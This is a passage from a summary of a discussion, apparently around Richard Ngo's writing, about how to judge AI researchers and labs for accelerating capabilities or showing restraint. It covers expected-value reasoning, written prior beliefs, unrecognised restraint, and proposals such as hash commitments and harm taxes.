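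### What people knew at the time

A record of results is a poor guide to whether a decision was sensible. Suppose a project has an 80 percent chance of gaining 5 months and a 20 percent chance of losing 15. Its expected gain is one month, so it may be worth trying. If it goes wrong, all 15 months belong in the record of its effects, but the people who chose it may have chosen well. Likewise, if a reckless project turns out well, its gains belong in the record, even though choosing it was a bad decision.

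The same standard should again apply to credit and blame. Someone who excuses acceleration because nobody could have foreseen it shouldn't take credit for benefits that nobody planned. For example, they shouldn't claim much credit for models that reason in readable text if the developers mainly wanted better answers.

People's memories of what they expected are unreliable, so it is better to use what they wrote beforehand. Ngo wants people to state which beliefs a major decision depends on, and to say publicly if those beliefs turn out to be wrong or if their reasons for the decision change. He argues that if Dario Amodei had openly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded better when the company began advancing them.

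Warnings that people ignored are also evidence of what they could have known. Ngo recently reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early posts that questioned AGI companies, and discovered that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he downvoted it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Beth Barnes's 2021 prediction that safety researchers would speed up AI is similar evidence, though it came too late to affect the decision to build GPT-3.

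A reasonable belief can also turn out to be wrong. One commenter who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing now says that recent events count against it. Ngo asks for this kind of updating and says he rarely sees it, though the commenter's change of mind doesn't show whether the argument was good in 2019.

### Credit for restraint

Jan Kulveit works at ACS, the group that kept its ideas about AI agents to itself in 2023. He told Ngo that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if ACS had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, until its funding improved in 2026.

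This is inconsistent with how people assign blame. If publishing an idea brings AI forward by three months, then keeping it secret delays AI by three months relative to publishing. A critic who blames someone for three months of acceleration because they published the idea should credit someone who kept it secret with three months of delay. If somebody else would have published the idea a week later, both the blame and the credit shrink to a week.

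Restraint is harder to verify than action, though. As one commenter joked, anyone can claim not to have done something. Outsiders usually can't tell a researcher who refused to join a lab from one who would never have received an offer. People who hold back may not know whether it helped, either. A commenter from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team pushed hard for EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, but he is now unsure whether this made any difference or whether he would do it again.

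The restraint that people do notice often comes from those who first gained power. Daniel Kokotajlo won wide respect for how he left OpenAI, but Kulveit points out that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo might never have joined, and then hardly anyone would have heard of him. Similarly, Anthropic gets credit for holding back an early version of Claude, which it could do only because it had already built one. Sam Marks makes the related point that reviews of past work favour action, especially action that leads to more power, because doing something has more visible effects than not doing it.

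Not everyone in the field rewards lab experience. Oliver Habryka says that in his own circle, having worked at a lab, especially on capabilities, badly damages a person's reputation. Ngo expects that groups which give credit for turning down jobs or withholding ideas will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small.

A reader suggested a way for researchers to prove that they had withheld a dangerous idea. They could publish a hash of their write-up, a short code that hides the text but can later prove it existed, and release the text once someone else had published the idea. One person had considered this but decided that a convincing write-up, perhaps with experiments, took too much effort. Another thought that having an idea was only a small part of making it work, so an unused idea might deserve little credit anyway.

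Another commenter proposed charging people for the harm they do, much as a government might tax pollution. This may be more practical, because harmful projects leave papers, products and grant records behind, whereas restraint often leaves no record. But someone would still have to estimate how much harm each project did and how much of it would have happened anyway.
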